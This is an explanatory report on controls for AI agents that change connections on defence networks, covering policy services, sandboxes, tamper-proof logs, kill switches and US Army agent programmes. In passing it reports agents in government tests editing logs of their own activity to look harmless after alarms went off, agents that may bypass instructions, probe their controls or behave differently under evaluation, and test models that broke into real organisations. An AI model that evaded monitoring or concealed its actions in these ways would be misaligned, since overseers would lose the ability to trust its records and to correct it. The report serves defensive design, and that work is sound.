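The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping it unilaterally. Systems would need a way for people to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The department would also keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For nuclear weapons, the draft goes beyond the 2025 provision by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to initiate a launch or detonation.

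These duties concern autonomous weapons and military AI, and none that Liang reports covers approving a link between networks. The bill that the Senate text largely follows, published by the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026), contains a general policy of "continuous and rigorous human oversight" for AI capabilities. But its provision on the duty of personnel to exercise judgement and monitor what they deploy specifies AI-enabled autonomous weapons. A register of near misses could still be useful for network agents if the department chose to include them.

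The House version instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves more of the detail to the department. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The act adds nothing to existing rules until both chambers agree on a final text. Congress still had to negotiate and pass one in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that parts of the text were still unsettled in early December.

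The previous year's act is already law, but it mostly sets up oversight of AI programmes. LawAI, which analyses AI law, lists a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and security requirements for buying AI systems. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, adds that each part of the intelligence community must track the safety and accountability of its AI. These measures might reveal that an agency had let an AI agent manage its connections badly, but probably only after the fact.

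| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Which connection decisions it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | No | Operators of critical infrastructure | New paths for an AI system; AI control of physical equipment |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | No | Government, infrastructure and industry | Outgoing traffic; anything the organisation rates as high-impact |
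| Australian Signals Directorate, 27 May 2026 | No | Large organisations and government | Any change of state, with an exception for narrow, preapproved and reversible actions |
| Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026 | No | Businesses, infrastructure and government | High-impact or sensitive changes |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | It is law, but states a policy | US government | Validation of nuclear command messages |
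| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | US defence department | None outside weapon systems |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with these duties from December 2027 | Civilian suppliers and users | Those made by an AI safety component |

### "Low-risk tasks only" and military use

The sharpest conflict is between the May guidance and what armed forces intend to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet they open the guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". A task that a mission depends on is hard to call low-risk. One of the partners, the US National Security Agency, is part of the defence department. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, has promised "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network", in a statement that Lawfare quotes.

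Read strictly, the limit would keep agents off nearly every American defence network, since even the unclassified NIPRNet carries sensitive data. Under a looser reading, the limit depends on the agent's task instead of the network. An agent that reports which printers on the secret network need toner is doing a low-risk job, as long as its account can't open the documents in the print queue.

Hegseth's promise covers AI models, and a model that only answers questions isn't an agent, so the promise conflicts with the guidance only when a model has tools and an important job. Even then, the guidance does little to constrain organisations, because it lets each one rate the risk of its own tasks and gives no outside body the power to overrule the rating. A ministry that wanted an agent to manage connections could call the work low-risk and claim to be following the guidance.

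The limit and the approval rules can work together, because a harmless task can lead to a dangerous action. For example, an agent doing the low-risk job of updating fuel figures might try to open a path into the planning network. The agencies want controls that stop an agent from taking that step by itself. On a strict reading, though, configuring links between defence networks is too sensitive for an agent even if a person approves every change. Drafting a proposal might be acceptable if the agent didn't need sensitive network plans to write it.

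### Connection decisions that slip between the rules

Ordinary American procedure fills part of the gap, because a defence system still needs an authority to connect and an official who accepts the risk. An AI agent can write the application, but it can't be that official. These requirements apply whether or not AI is involved, so an agency can't avoid them by arguing about what counts as an agent.

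But the procedure is strongest when different officials control the two systems. Two systems under the same authorising official need no formal agreement, so an agent rearranging connections between them would need fewer people's consent. An official could also sign a standing permission that was much too broad. The Australian tests of narrow scope, advance approval and reversibility would rule out many such permissions, but American officials are not obliged to apply them.

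The rules are also weak on changes to existing links, such as making the fuel link two-way. CISA and its partners require approval for new connection paths, but an agent could treat this change as an edit to an existing path. The egress example in the May guidance covers the new return traffic only as data leaving the planning network, although the logistics network is the one that becomes easier to attack. The Australian wording on "state-changing actions" covers the edit on both networks, unless someone has approved "routine updates" in advance.

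## How are the limits enforced in the network?

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions. The headquarters could tell its fuel agent never to open a link that the officials haven't approved, and the agent would probably comply most of the time, but nothing in the network would stop it if it didn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective. An agent can also lose an instruction during a long task, when the software compresses earlier text to fit the amount the model can take in at once.

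Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests repeating critical instructions but advises organisations not to rely on instructions alone. The NCSC takes a similar view of the safeguards that developers build into their models, which may fail in higher-risk settings. A limit holds against a disobedient agent only if it is enforced by something outside the agent that the agent can't change.

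Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the NCSC's interim advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will replace it. The joint guidance from May has more technical detail but no tests of how well its measures work, so both documents show what security agencies recommend but not how often the measures have stopped an agent.

### Proving identity and checking policy

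The joint guidance lists its technical measures separately, but the headquarters could combine them into one procedure for the link its agent has requested, an hourly one-way feed from the fuel-records server to the planning server.

An agent first proves its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of authorised agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. The agent proves its identity again before every privileged action. Typically, a service sends it a random number, the agent signs the number with its secret key, and the service checks the signature against the registry. The number changes each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded exchange. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

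None of this shows that the request is sensible. If someone has planted a malicious instruction in a document that the agent reads, the agent will make the wrong request even though its identity and code are correct. Attackers can also steal keys, which is easier when an organisation never changes them or shares one among several agents.

The agent's request then goes to a policy service, a separate program that decides whether to allow it. The agencies recommend a central service of this kind that checks identity and permission for every request. Checking every request is the main idea of zero trust, under which being on the right network does not by itself give a user or program permission. Heaton writes in *What NCSC said this month* that the network people are on is no longer useful evidence of who they are or what they should be allowed to do.

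At the headquarters, the policy service checks the request against written rules. It would let the agent read the fuel table, and it would reject outright a request to link every logistics machine to every planning machine. This request is for a narrow link, which needs a person's approval, so the service holds it and alerts the two authorising officials.

Checking every request also stops an agent from relying on a permission that someone has since withdrawn. If the headquarters sent each hourly fuel transfer through its policy service, an official who withdrew permission just after noon would stop the one o'clock transfer.

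The policy service enforces the rules people write, even bad ones. The agencies suggest also having a second agent check new tasks against policy. That agent might catch a request that the rule writers didn't foresee, but it is less predictable than fixed rules, so it makes more sense as an extra check than as a replacement. The policy service also can't check requests that never reach it. Many older systems accept any traffic from inside their own network, so an agent that can reach one directly can bypass the service.

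### From approval to a changed firewall

The network can block a link until the officials approve it, although it can't make them read the request carefully. It can also reject any change that differs from what they approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. The officials would sign the full text of the change, including the two servers, the type of message, the direction and the schedule. If anyone later replaced the fuel server's name with "any", the signature would no longer match and the change would fail.

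Once the officials have signed, the policy service issues a credential that works only for this change and only for a short time, such as ten minutes. The agencies recommend these "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions, in place of passwords that last for months or years. The agent does not need to hold the credential. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program between the agent and the other system, to insert credentials into requests without showing them to the agent.

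A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but a change it authorises, such as the firewall rule, can stay in force long after the credential expires. The headquarters would have to give the rule its own expiry date, or have someone check periodically whether the planners still need the feed.

A component other than the requesting agent then makes the change. The agencies recommend separate roles with clear boundaries, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They leave the details open, but the names suggest that at the headquarters a reader might look at fuel tables and network settings, an orchestrator might plan the work and draft the request, and only the actuator could change the firewall.

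In the original plan, a network engineer acts as the actuator. If the headquarters automated this job, it could use a short conventional program instead of an AI to check the signatures and enter the rule. Staff could test the program much more thoroughly than an AI agent because the same input would always produce the same result.

Separate roles prevent one compromised component from carrying out every step, but a mistake can still pass from one component to the next. If the reader reports the wrong address for the planning server, the orchestrator will draft an incorrect request. The officials may sign it, and the actuator would then enter it exactly as signed.

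Even without permission to change anything, the reader can also do damage. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, notes that an agent can leak data if it sees private information, reads outside material and can make outbound connections. Even fetching a web page can trigger an action at the other end, such as a password reset. The headquarters would need to restrict where its reader can send requests as well as what it can read.

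### A log the agent can't edit

At each step, the component that acts also sends a record to a log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. Turner adds that the NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter afterwards, where possible, and wants organisations to keep the agent's own transcripts alongside records of access, proxy activity and network traffic. Investigators can then compare what the agent reported with what the firewall recorded.

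*Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, some agents edited traces of their earlier activity to look harmless after alarms went off. Those agents had open internet access and lacked the safeguards of public products, so the tests don't show how often a restricted agent would do the same.

Even a perfect log cannot prevent a bad change. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after incidents in other AI evaluations that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own. At the headquarters, a log might show within seconds that someone had opened the wrong link, but any data that had already crossed would still be on the other network.

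### Restricting what the agent can reach

The request procedure achieves little if the agent can log in to the firewall directly. The NCSC advises running every agent in a sandbox, a contained environment that controls what the agent can reach. Heaton lists five things to restrict: where the code runs, the agent's network connections, what it can do on its own machine, its credentials and the data it can access. Least privilege applies to all five. An agent that can reach only one server still has too much access if its password opens every database on that server.

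The NCSC recommends refusing all network connections by default and then allowing only those the task requires. Heaton sets out the NCSC's model, which has four levels of restriction. The last two columns of the table below apply these levels to the fuel agent.

| Level | What the agent can reach | At the invented headquarters | What the level does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on the internet | The agent could look up a depot's address or send the fuel table to any website | Leaks, or harmful instructions from any web page |
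| 2 | Only destinations on an approved list | The agent could reach the fuel-records server and the few others it needs | Misuse of an approved destination; errors in the list |
| 3 | Only the service that runs the AI model | Another component would have to bring the fuel figures into the sandbox | Sensitive data going to whoever runs the model |
| 4 | Nothing outside; the model runs inside the sandbox | The model and the figures would both be on the agent's own isolated equipment | Bad advice; harmful instructions in files that staff bring in |

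Level 3 is a poor choice for secret data if an outside company runs the model, because everything in the agent's prompts leaves the network. The headquarters could instead run the model on its own secret network, or go to level 4. Turner reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with the tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust approach for particularly high-risk activities.

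The levels can also make an agent on a classified network seem more contained than it is. The network may have no internet connection, but the agent might still reach every other machine on it. The headquarters would need an allowlist for internal destinations too. Without one, its agent could reach all 400 logistics machines even with no outside connection.

An allowlist is easy to write for the fuel agent, which needs only a few destinations. It is much harder to write for an agent that maintains a whole network, because someone has to know every connection the network relies on. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wants more research on how to prove this kind of thing. His examples in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* include showing conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients connect by, and establishing which network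 calls a system could ever make. Without that knowledge, staff may leave out a connection that an essential service needs, or write a very broad entry to avoid that risk.

Where a list can't give enough control, the NCSC suggests a proxy that can parse the type of traffic involved and requires manual approval for communications outside the agreed boundary. This catches destinations that nobody foresaw when writing the list, but it requires people to make more decisions and adds delay.

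### Isolating the computer

An allowlist on the firewall doesn't protect the fuel records from an agent that runs on the computer where they are stored, because the agent might read or damage them without sending anything over the network.

The NCSC has a parallel model for isolating computers. As Turner describes it, an agent at the bottom of the scale runs alongside other workloads without isolation, and an agent at the top has dedicated hardware. The options in between include containers, which keep programs apart but share one operating system, and virtual machines, which have their own operating systems but share the physical computer.

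The two models measure different things, so the headquarters would have to choose a level on each. An agent on dedicated hardware can still have unrestricted internet access, and an agent with no network access can still share a computer with secret files.

The NCSC also advises separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine. With this separation, a fault or break-in on the agent's machine doesn't automatically expose the proxy that holds the credentials. But isolation doesn't limit what an agent does with access it legitimately has. An agent whose account may overwrite fuel records can still do so from dedicated hardware.

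Isolation can also fail. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation, with regular checks of how the layers are configured. The checks matter even if the agent never tries to escape. In the Anthropic tests, two companies believed the test environment had no internet access when it did. As a basic check, staff could go inside the sandbox and try to reach an address that the rules should block. They could repeat this after every network change.

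### Passing data between classifications

If the planning network is secret and the logistics network is not, the headquarters would need a cross-domain solution between them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes cross-domain architecture as preventing unauthorised flows of data, for example from a classified to an unclassified network, while allowing authorised transfers. The NCSC published new guidance on the subject in May 2026.

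A basic firewall mainly controls which machines can exchange traffic and by what route. A cross-domain solution typically checks the content as well. It ends the incoming connection, extracts the data, checks them against a fixed format and sends a new message to the other side. For the fuel feed, the format might allow only a depot code, a fuel type, a number of litres and a time. A message containing a paragraph of text would fail the check, so nobody could use the feed to pass written instructions to an AI on the planning network.

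A false figure in the correct format would still get through. If a depot held 4,000 litres and the message gave 40,000, the device could not detect the error. Staff could add a rule to reject any figure above the depot's capacity, but that wouldn't catch a smaller error. Free text, such as an intelligence report, is harder to check because it has no short list of valid values.

A data diode is hardware that makes a link one-way. It has a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other and no return path. An agent that could edit firewall rules still couldn't reverse a data diode by changing settings, because someone would have to install new equipment.

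A data diode's protection depends on the direction in which it carries data. One that carries data into the planning network stops secrets from leaving through that link, but a harmful file could still come in. If a power plant uses one to send readings out, no command can come back through it, but sensitive readings could still leave. Neither protects against a second link that someone has forgotten.

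The receiver also can't acknowledge a message or ask for it again. The headquarters could number its hourly updates so that planners who received number 14 and then number 16 would know that number 15 was missing. They would then have to telephone the logistics staff or wait for the next update.

A one-way link, such as a data diode, doesn't prevent people from following an AI's bad advice. A waterworks might use one to send pump readings to an AI, which might then wrongly recommend raising the pressure. The AI can't send a command back through the link, but the pressure will still rise if an operator enters the recommended setting at the control desk.

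### Sending data out to the AI

An agent that fetches its own data needs an account on the system that holds the data and an open network path to it. The headquarters could avoid both by having the fuel-records server send data out. Every hour, the server would write a small table of totals for each depot and send it to a separate machine, where the agent would read it. An attacker who took over the agent would get totals up to an hour old, but would have no account on the server with which to change the records or look up anything the table left out.

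This protection depends on what people put in the table. If someone adds delivery routes and suppliers' names in case the agent needs them later, the copy becomes much more useful to an attacker. But a small table limits which questions the agent can answer. The agent could request another column, though a person would have to approve the change.

The agent could still influence systems it can't access. If another program automatically ordered fuel on the agent's recommendation, a bad recommendation would affect the order without the agent logging in to anything.

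The planners' feed may not need an agent. An ordinary program could send the same table straight from the fuel-records server to the planning server on a schedule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend considering such alternatives for repetitive tasks because they may carry less risk than agentic AI. The headquarters' agent could still propose the feed and monitor its logs without handling the data in transit.

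### Halting an agent

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately at any time. Turner reports that ending the agent's own process may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to quickly restrict its network access and cut its communication with the model. Cutting off the model is useful if the agent has created other agents that depend on the same model, since staff may not find them all immediately.

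Some of the enforcement can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and default settings that make it stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. If the fuel agent suddenly requested links to 20 servers, the policy service could refuse all its requests until the duty officer had investigated. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

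An automatic trigger catches only behaviour that someone has defined as unusual. An agent that made one plausible but mistaken request a day might never set it off. Halting the agent leaves its earlier work in place. The firewall would keep every rule the actuator had entered, and the planning server would keep every figure it had received. Staff would have to search the log for the links the agent had requested and decide which to close, since the planners might by then depend on some of them.

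## How do defence organisations use AI on their networks today?

The US Army already has AI agents working on its part of the defence network, and the officials in charge plan to give them more freedom. These agents may end up changing or cutting connections themselves. The wider defence department is also testing AI that prepares the paperwork officials read before they let new software run. This AI affects the network less directly, by shaping what officials know about a system when they decide whether to accept it.

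Most of the public detail about these programmes comes from officials' speeches and from documents that the US Army sent to potential suppliers. The programmes are American, and practice in other countries may differ.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks networks for the US Army, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, revealed the task force in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The task force had only eight to ten members, both civilian and military.

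Each agent gets a job that a person already does. The early jobs included developer, data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder) and exploitation analyst (who studies ways into a target's systems). Some agents also work as a red team, playing the attacker to find weaknesses. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, the kind of team that defends military networks. This doesn't necessarily mean that the team was operating, although Eubank added that the task force had built the roles and was training agents for them.

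Agents were on the live network by August. Eubank said then that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", which, according to DefenseScoop, search the defence network every day. An element could be one agent or many, so the scale is hard to judge from that number.

An agent qualifies for this work much as a soldier does. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports Eubank's description of the process in *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, trains for the role, then goes on a mission with a person watching. When it makes a mistake, staff correct and retrain it. According to Lawrence, the agents operate in a sandbox before the command lets them into the Army's part of the network "over time". The task force needed about 45 days to create and train agents that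 mimicked human workflows.

Qualifying agents the same way as people has a weakness. A host analyst who handles ten practice intrusions well will probably handle the eleventh sensibly, and will probably call someone if it looks strange. An agent may do neither, and the May guidance warns that agents can behave differently during evaluation. Retraining an agent to correct a fault can also disrupt behaviour it had already got right, so ideally it would take the whole test again afterwards.

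### Daily checks and the human in the loop

"All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," Eubank said on 12 October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Taken strictly, this would mean that a person must approve every agent action before it takes effect. But in the same remarks he described a looser arrangement, in which every team of agents checks in with a human team daily and people check the work. In August he had said that people were "in and on the loop". A person on the loop usually watches and can step in, but doesn't approve each action.

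These descriptions are compatible if the agents mostly search for intruders and report what they find, since a search that changes nothing needs less approval. They are harder to reconcile if the agents can change settings. For example, if an agent at the invented headquarters opened a firewall port at 9 a.m. and staff checked its work at 5 p.m., the port would have been open for eight hours. It is unclear from Eubank's remarks which kind of work the agents do without a person's prior approval.

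*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside Army Cyber Command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. If the board approves, it gives the agent pre-delegated authority over that kind of task. Eubank said the command writes guardrails from what human operators have learned over the years, and then asks "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" He had also told reporters in April that the aim was "not just about augmenting the human", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). In the remarks that Lawrence and MeriTalk report, he didn't give a test that an agent must pass before a guardrail is removed.

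Eubank has been firmer about responsibility. In August he said that people were responsible for all risk and that the command hadn't let any agent assume risk on its own behalf. But he also said that staff ask every day whether a given risk is one "an agent can answer". An agent can act on a risk decision, but someone in the command remains responsible for it.

Since 8 September, a department-wide Pentagon instruction has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes. The instruction governs software development, so it would cover an agent that rewrote a firewall's own program. An agent is more likely to change a connection by adding a rule to a firewall already in use, which the instruction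 may not cover.

### The claim that no agent has strayed

Lawrence reports that Eubank said none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point" and attributed this to a "tight framework". The claim rests on Eubank's word alone, but it could easily be true because the agents have narrow roles and, as he put it, "they're only allowed to do so much".

But the statement can only cover what the command has noticed. No one in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI's email arrived. The statement also depends on what counts as straying, which might or might not include an agent reading a file that it has permission to read but doesn't need.

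The command could support the claim by publishing how many tasks the agents have done, how often the network refused their requests, and whether the agents' records match the firewall's. The refusals would be particularly useful because they would help distinguish agents that never try to leave their limits from agents that try every day and fail. Neither kind has strayed, in a sense, but only the first is a good candidate for fewer guardrails.

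The claims about speed have the same problem. According to Ceder, Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Neither account explains how anyone measured the quality of the results or how long people spent checking them, even though producing work faster does not reduce the amount to be reviewed.

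Army Cyber Command is less cautious about using AI for attack than for defence. It is seeking offensive agents that operate with "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

### Project Griffin

The U.S. Army's Project Griffin would let an AI act against intruders without waiting for a person to act. It grew out of an exercise on 27 April 2026, when the Army brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). They discussed how to respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, then narrowed about 20 ideas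 to three projects, the first of which was Griffin.

The Army wants a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. *Army seeks Project Griffin*, from Intelligence Community News, reproduces the Army's description of how it would work. Sensors and security tools would send their alerts to IRON, which would separate genuine threats from false alarms. If the activity passed a set threshold, IRON would trigger a response from an existing security tool, such as isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It would also open or update a service ticket for each action, so that staff could see afterwards what it did.

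Isolating a computer and blocking traffic both cut connections, so IRON would have authority, delegated in advance, to end a link, which is one part of a connection decision. Pugh described the October awards as covering "autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or a response made together with an operator. In August he had said the agents might "perhaps in the future" respond autonomously, and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

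The Army has asked suppliers to let administrators set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine how strongly IRON responds, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Administrators must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels of response within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands IRON has already sent. For now, IRON's commands fall into seven functions, which range from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities.

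A temporary firewall block fits the Australian Signals Directorate's conditions for autonomous action well, since it can be narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Patching fits them less well, because a patch can force a restart or break another program, and removing it doesn't always restore the previous state. Even undoing a block needs care, because it reopens a route. If IRON was right about the intruder, an administrator who undoes the block to restore a missing fuel feed also lets the intruder back in.

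The thresholds matter because most network traffic is harmless. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that the Army's existing monitoring tool, Panoptic Junction, had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity as a prototype. The figure comes without a false-alarm rate, which matters just as much for an automatic system. Suppose a network has a million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. If the tool catches 87 of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and about 92% of the events it flags are harmless. An analyst can dismiss false alarms, but a system that blocked every flagged event would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate exchanges a day to stop 87 hostile ones.

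Administrators could raise the threshold, but IRON would then miss more attacks. They could also set a high threshold for isolating a server and a lower one for a block that expires in five minutes. An enemy might try to exploit either setting by making a fuel server's traffic look hostile until IRON cut the server off.

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that if the agents themselves were vulnerable, they would give attackers a new target and leave the Army worse off.

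The Army received more than 100 proposals and expected to announce two winners on 16 October. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* dates the announcement to 26 October and names the winners as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. They share $2.6 million for a pilot, a small sum for a system meant to defend the Army's networks. The Army requires the kill switch and the undo function, and it can use the pilot to find out whether they work.

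### The Agent Network

The Pentagon's Agent Network has a wider purpose than cyber defence. The department unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The network connects AI agents with staff who need to analyse operational data and choose between courses of action. It is also meant to speed up tasks that now need people to coordinate across several systems. Its first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting.

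The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That promise doesn't cover decisions about which databases the agents may read. An agent that combines intelligence from several sources needs access to all of them, and that access can itself link systems, as with the fuel agent that had an account on two networks.

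An AI can also create secrets by combining data. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example that MeriTalk reported in November. A military organisation lets an AI read maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will probably struggle in the next 60 days. The AI works out an answer that was in none of the documents and would be more useful to an enemy than any of them. An allowlist of sources wouldn't prevent this, because the AI used only approved sources.

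The department has also taken steps to put more AI on classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reports that in May the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their products in its Impact Level 6 and 7 environments, which handle classified work. US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency set up a joint task force to assess how to run commercial models safely on their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays Politico's reporting from three people familiar with the effort. The agreements and the task force show what the department intends to run on these networks, but not what authority the AI will have there.

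### AI in the approval of software

Before software can run on a defence network, somebody has to prepare evidence about its security. Somebody else reviews the evidence and recommends approval or rejection. An authorising official then decides whether to accept the risk. AI could be used in any of these jobs, and officials who talk about "automating authorisation" don't always say which they mean.

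The Software Fast Track, launched in spring 2025, is the Pentagon's main attempt to speed up software authorization. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, the department would set common security requirements, outside assessors would check whether suppliers meet a federal standard for secure software development, and AI would handle repetitive compliance tasks and monitor the software's condition. More than 400 industry responses informed the plan.

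Outside companies can assess software, but *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) explains that accepting the risk and issuing an authorisation is a government function that officials can't delegate to contractors. George Lamb, who directs information network capabilities at the department, said of the programme that "we're going to be outsourcing the authority", which is probably a loose way of describing outsourcing the assessment.

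In 2026 the department also began a pilot of AI agents for authorisation paperwork. Stanley said that generative AI could prepare much of the compliance evidence that people now type out in long documents, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. He hoped to shorten a process that he said could take two years, by which time the software may be out of date.

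The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened on 23 October 2026, automates similar work. Companies submit code, and the system scans it in an isolated environment for weaknesses and checks it against security requirements. It also produces standard documents for the officials who decide. The Army claims that evaluations can now take minutes, compared with six to eight months or longer for some suppliers in the past. The minutes cover only the scan, while the months may include a lot of waiting, and an official still has to make the decision afterwards.

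Officials propose that AI do much of the preparation and that people decide whether to accept the risk. It is less clear who makes the recommendation in between. Rob Vietmeyer, the department's chief software officer, wants live dashboards that help someone answer "Am I ready to push deploy on it or not?" In practice, a green dashboard serves as a recommendation to approve, even if nobody intended it to.

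The AI agents on the Army's network may already be involved in authorisation paperwork. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*, citing Breaking Defense, reports that Army agents work on cyber-security risk management, which includes authorisation.

### Where the approval process gets stuck

Katherine Carroll, a US major, wrote the August 2026 report *Outpaced* as a Space Force fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She looked for baseline figures on how long authorisations take and found none for the whole process or its stages. Stanley's figure of two years may be accurate for some systems, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much time his pilot saves.

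Carroll instead drew on government documents, congressional testimony and the experience of people who work in the approval process. She concludes that a first-time applicant loses a disproportionate share of the time in the first half of the process, often before anyone assesses the software. The applicant has to find an authorising official with the right authority and some free time, but the department publishes no full directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. The applicant must then find out what that official requires, which may be written only on a website that the applicant can't open. In one security company's internal survey of 20 projects, approval took up to 36 months, and more than half the projects lost time waiting for access to such sites.

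If Carroll is right, AI that writes documents will help new suppliers less than Stanley suggests, because it speeds up a later stage. It should help more with software that is already authorised and needs frequent updates.

Her account of how officials read the documents is more worrying. An authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Officials often lack deep technical knowledge of each system, so they judge how careful the applicant was by how complete and familiar the paperwork looks. Paperwork that "looks right" gets through more easily, whatever the state of the system. Generative AI is very good at producing such paperwork, so once every applicant uses it, complete and familiar-looking documents will no longer be even weak evidence of a careful team.

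### CSET's five recommendations

Carroll wants AI to do more than write documents. Her recommendations refer to "critical controls", the few security measures that an official considers essential out of a federal catalogue of over 1,000.

| Carroll's recommendation | What AI would do | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the critical controls and which systems each official may approve | Help applicants find the right official | Whether to accept the system |
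| Put all applications in one machine-readable format | Fill in forms and turn the data into readable text | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Pay for continuous AI red teams | Attack the system repeatedly and report weaknesses | Which weaknesses to fix, and whether the system may keep running |
| Experiment with "reciprocity agents" | Collect security assessments from other agencies' databases | Whether the agents are accurate and safe enough for wider use |
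| Accept other officials' authorisations automatically | Watch for new risks as the software spreads | Which systems to exclude, and what to do about new risks |

The AI red teams would change the evidence most. Once a system met the critical controls, officials would rely on continuous attacks by AI agents instead of working through the remaining controls as a checklist. The attacks would test the system in its current state, which a document written earlier may not describe. But a red team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. The agents would also have permission to attack defence systems, and Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Carroll accepts that some staff will need deep technical knowledge to build guardrails that stop the agents turning against the systems they test.

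A reciprocity agent would need to read all the separate databases where defence, intelligence and civilian agencies keep their assessments, so that it could find work for others to reuse. It would then have access to a collection of known weaknesses in government systems, which would make it an extremely attractive target. Carroll calls this the most pressing risk of the idea. She proposes starting with low-impact, unclassified systems, having a joint task force audit the agents, and permanently excluding the networks that command nuclear weapons.

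Automatic acceptance goes furthest in taking decisions away from people, though it doesn't give them to an AI. An authorisation now covers particular software in a particular setting, including its users and their mission, so a second organisation generally needs its own. For defined classes of system, Carroll would let an authorisation from any defence or intelligence official apply elsewhere immediately. At the invented headquarters, software that the logistics official had approved could go straight onto the planning network. To keep it out, the planning official would have to argue for putting it on a "no list". AI red teams would look for problems, and officials could act on what they found, but nobody would have accepted the risk for the planning network specifically.

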